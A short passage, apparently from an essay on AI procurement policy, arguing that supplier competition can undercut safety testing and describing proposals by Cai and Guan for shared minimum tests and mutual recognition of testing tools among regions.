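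Competition among suppliers also lowers prices more than it improves safety. A supplier that insists on careful testing can lose the contract to one that doesn't, and Bajaj counts the absence of "Western regulatory demands" among WAICO's attractions. Developing countries could limit this problem by agreeing on minimum tests that every supplier has to pass. As a first step, Cai and Guan propose that regions recognise one another's testing tools, so that a small country could rely on a neighbour's results without building its own laboratory.
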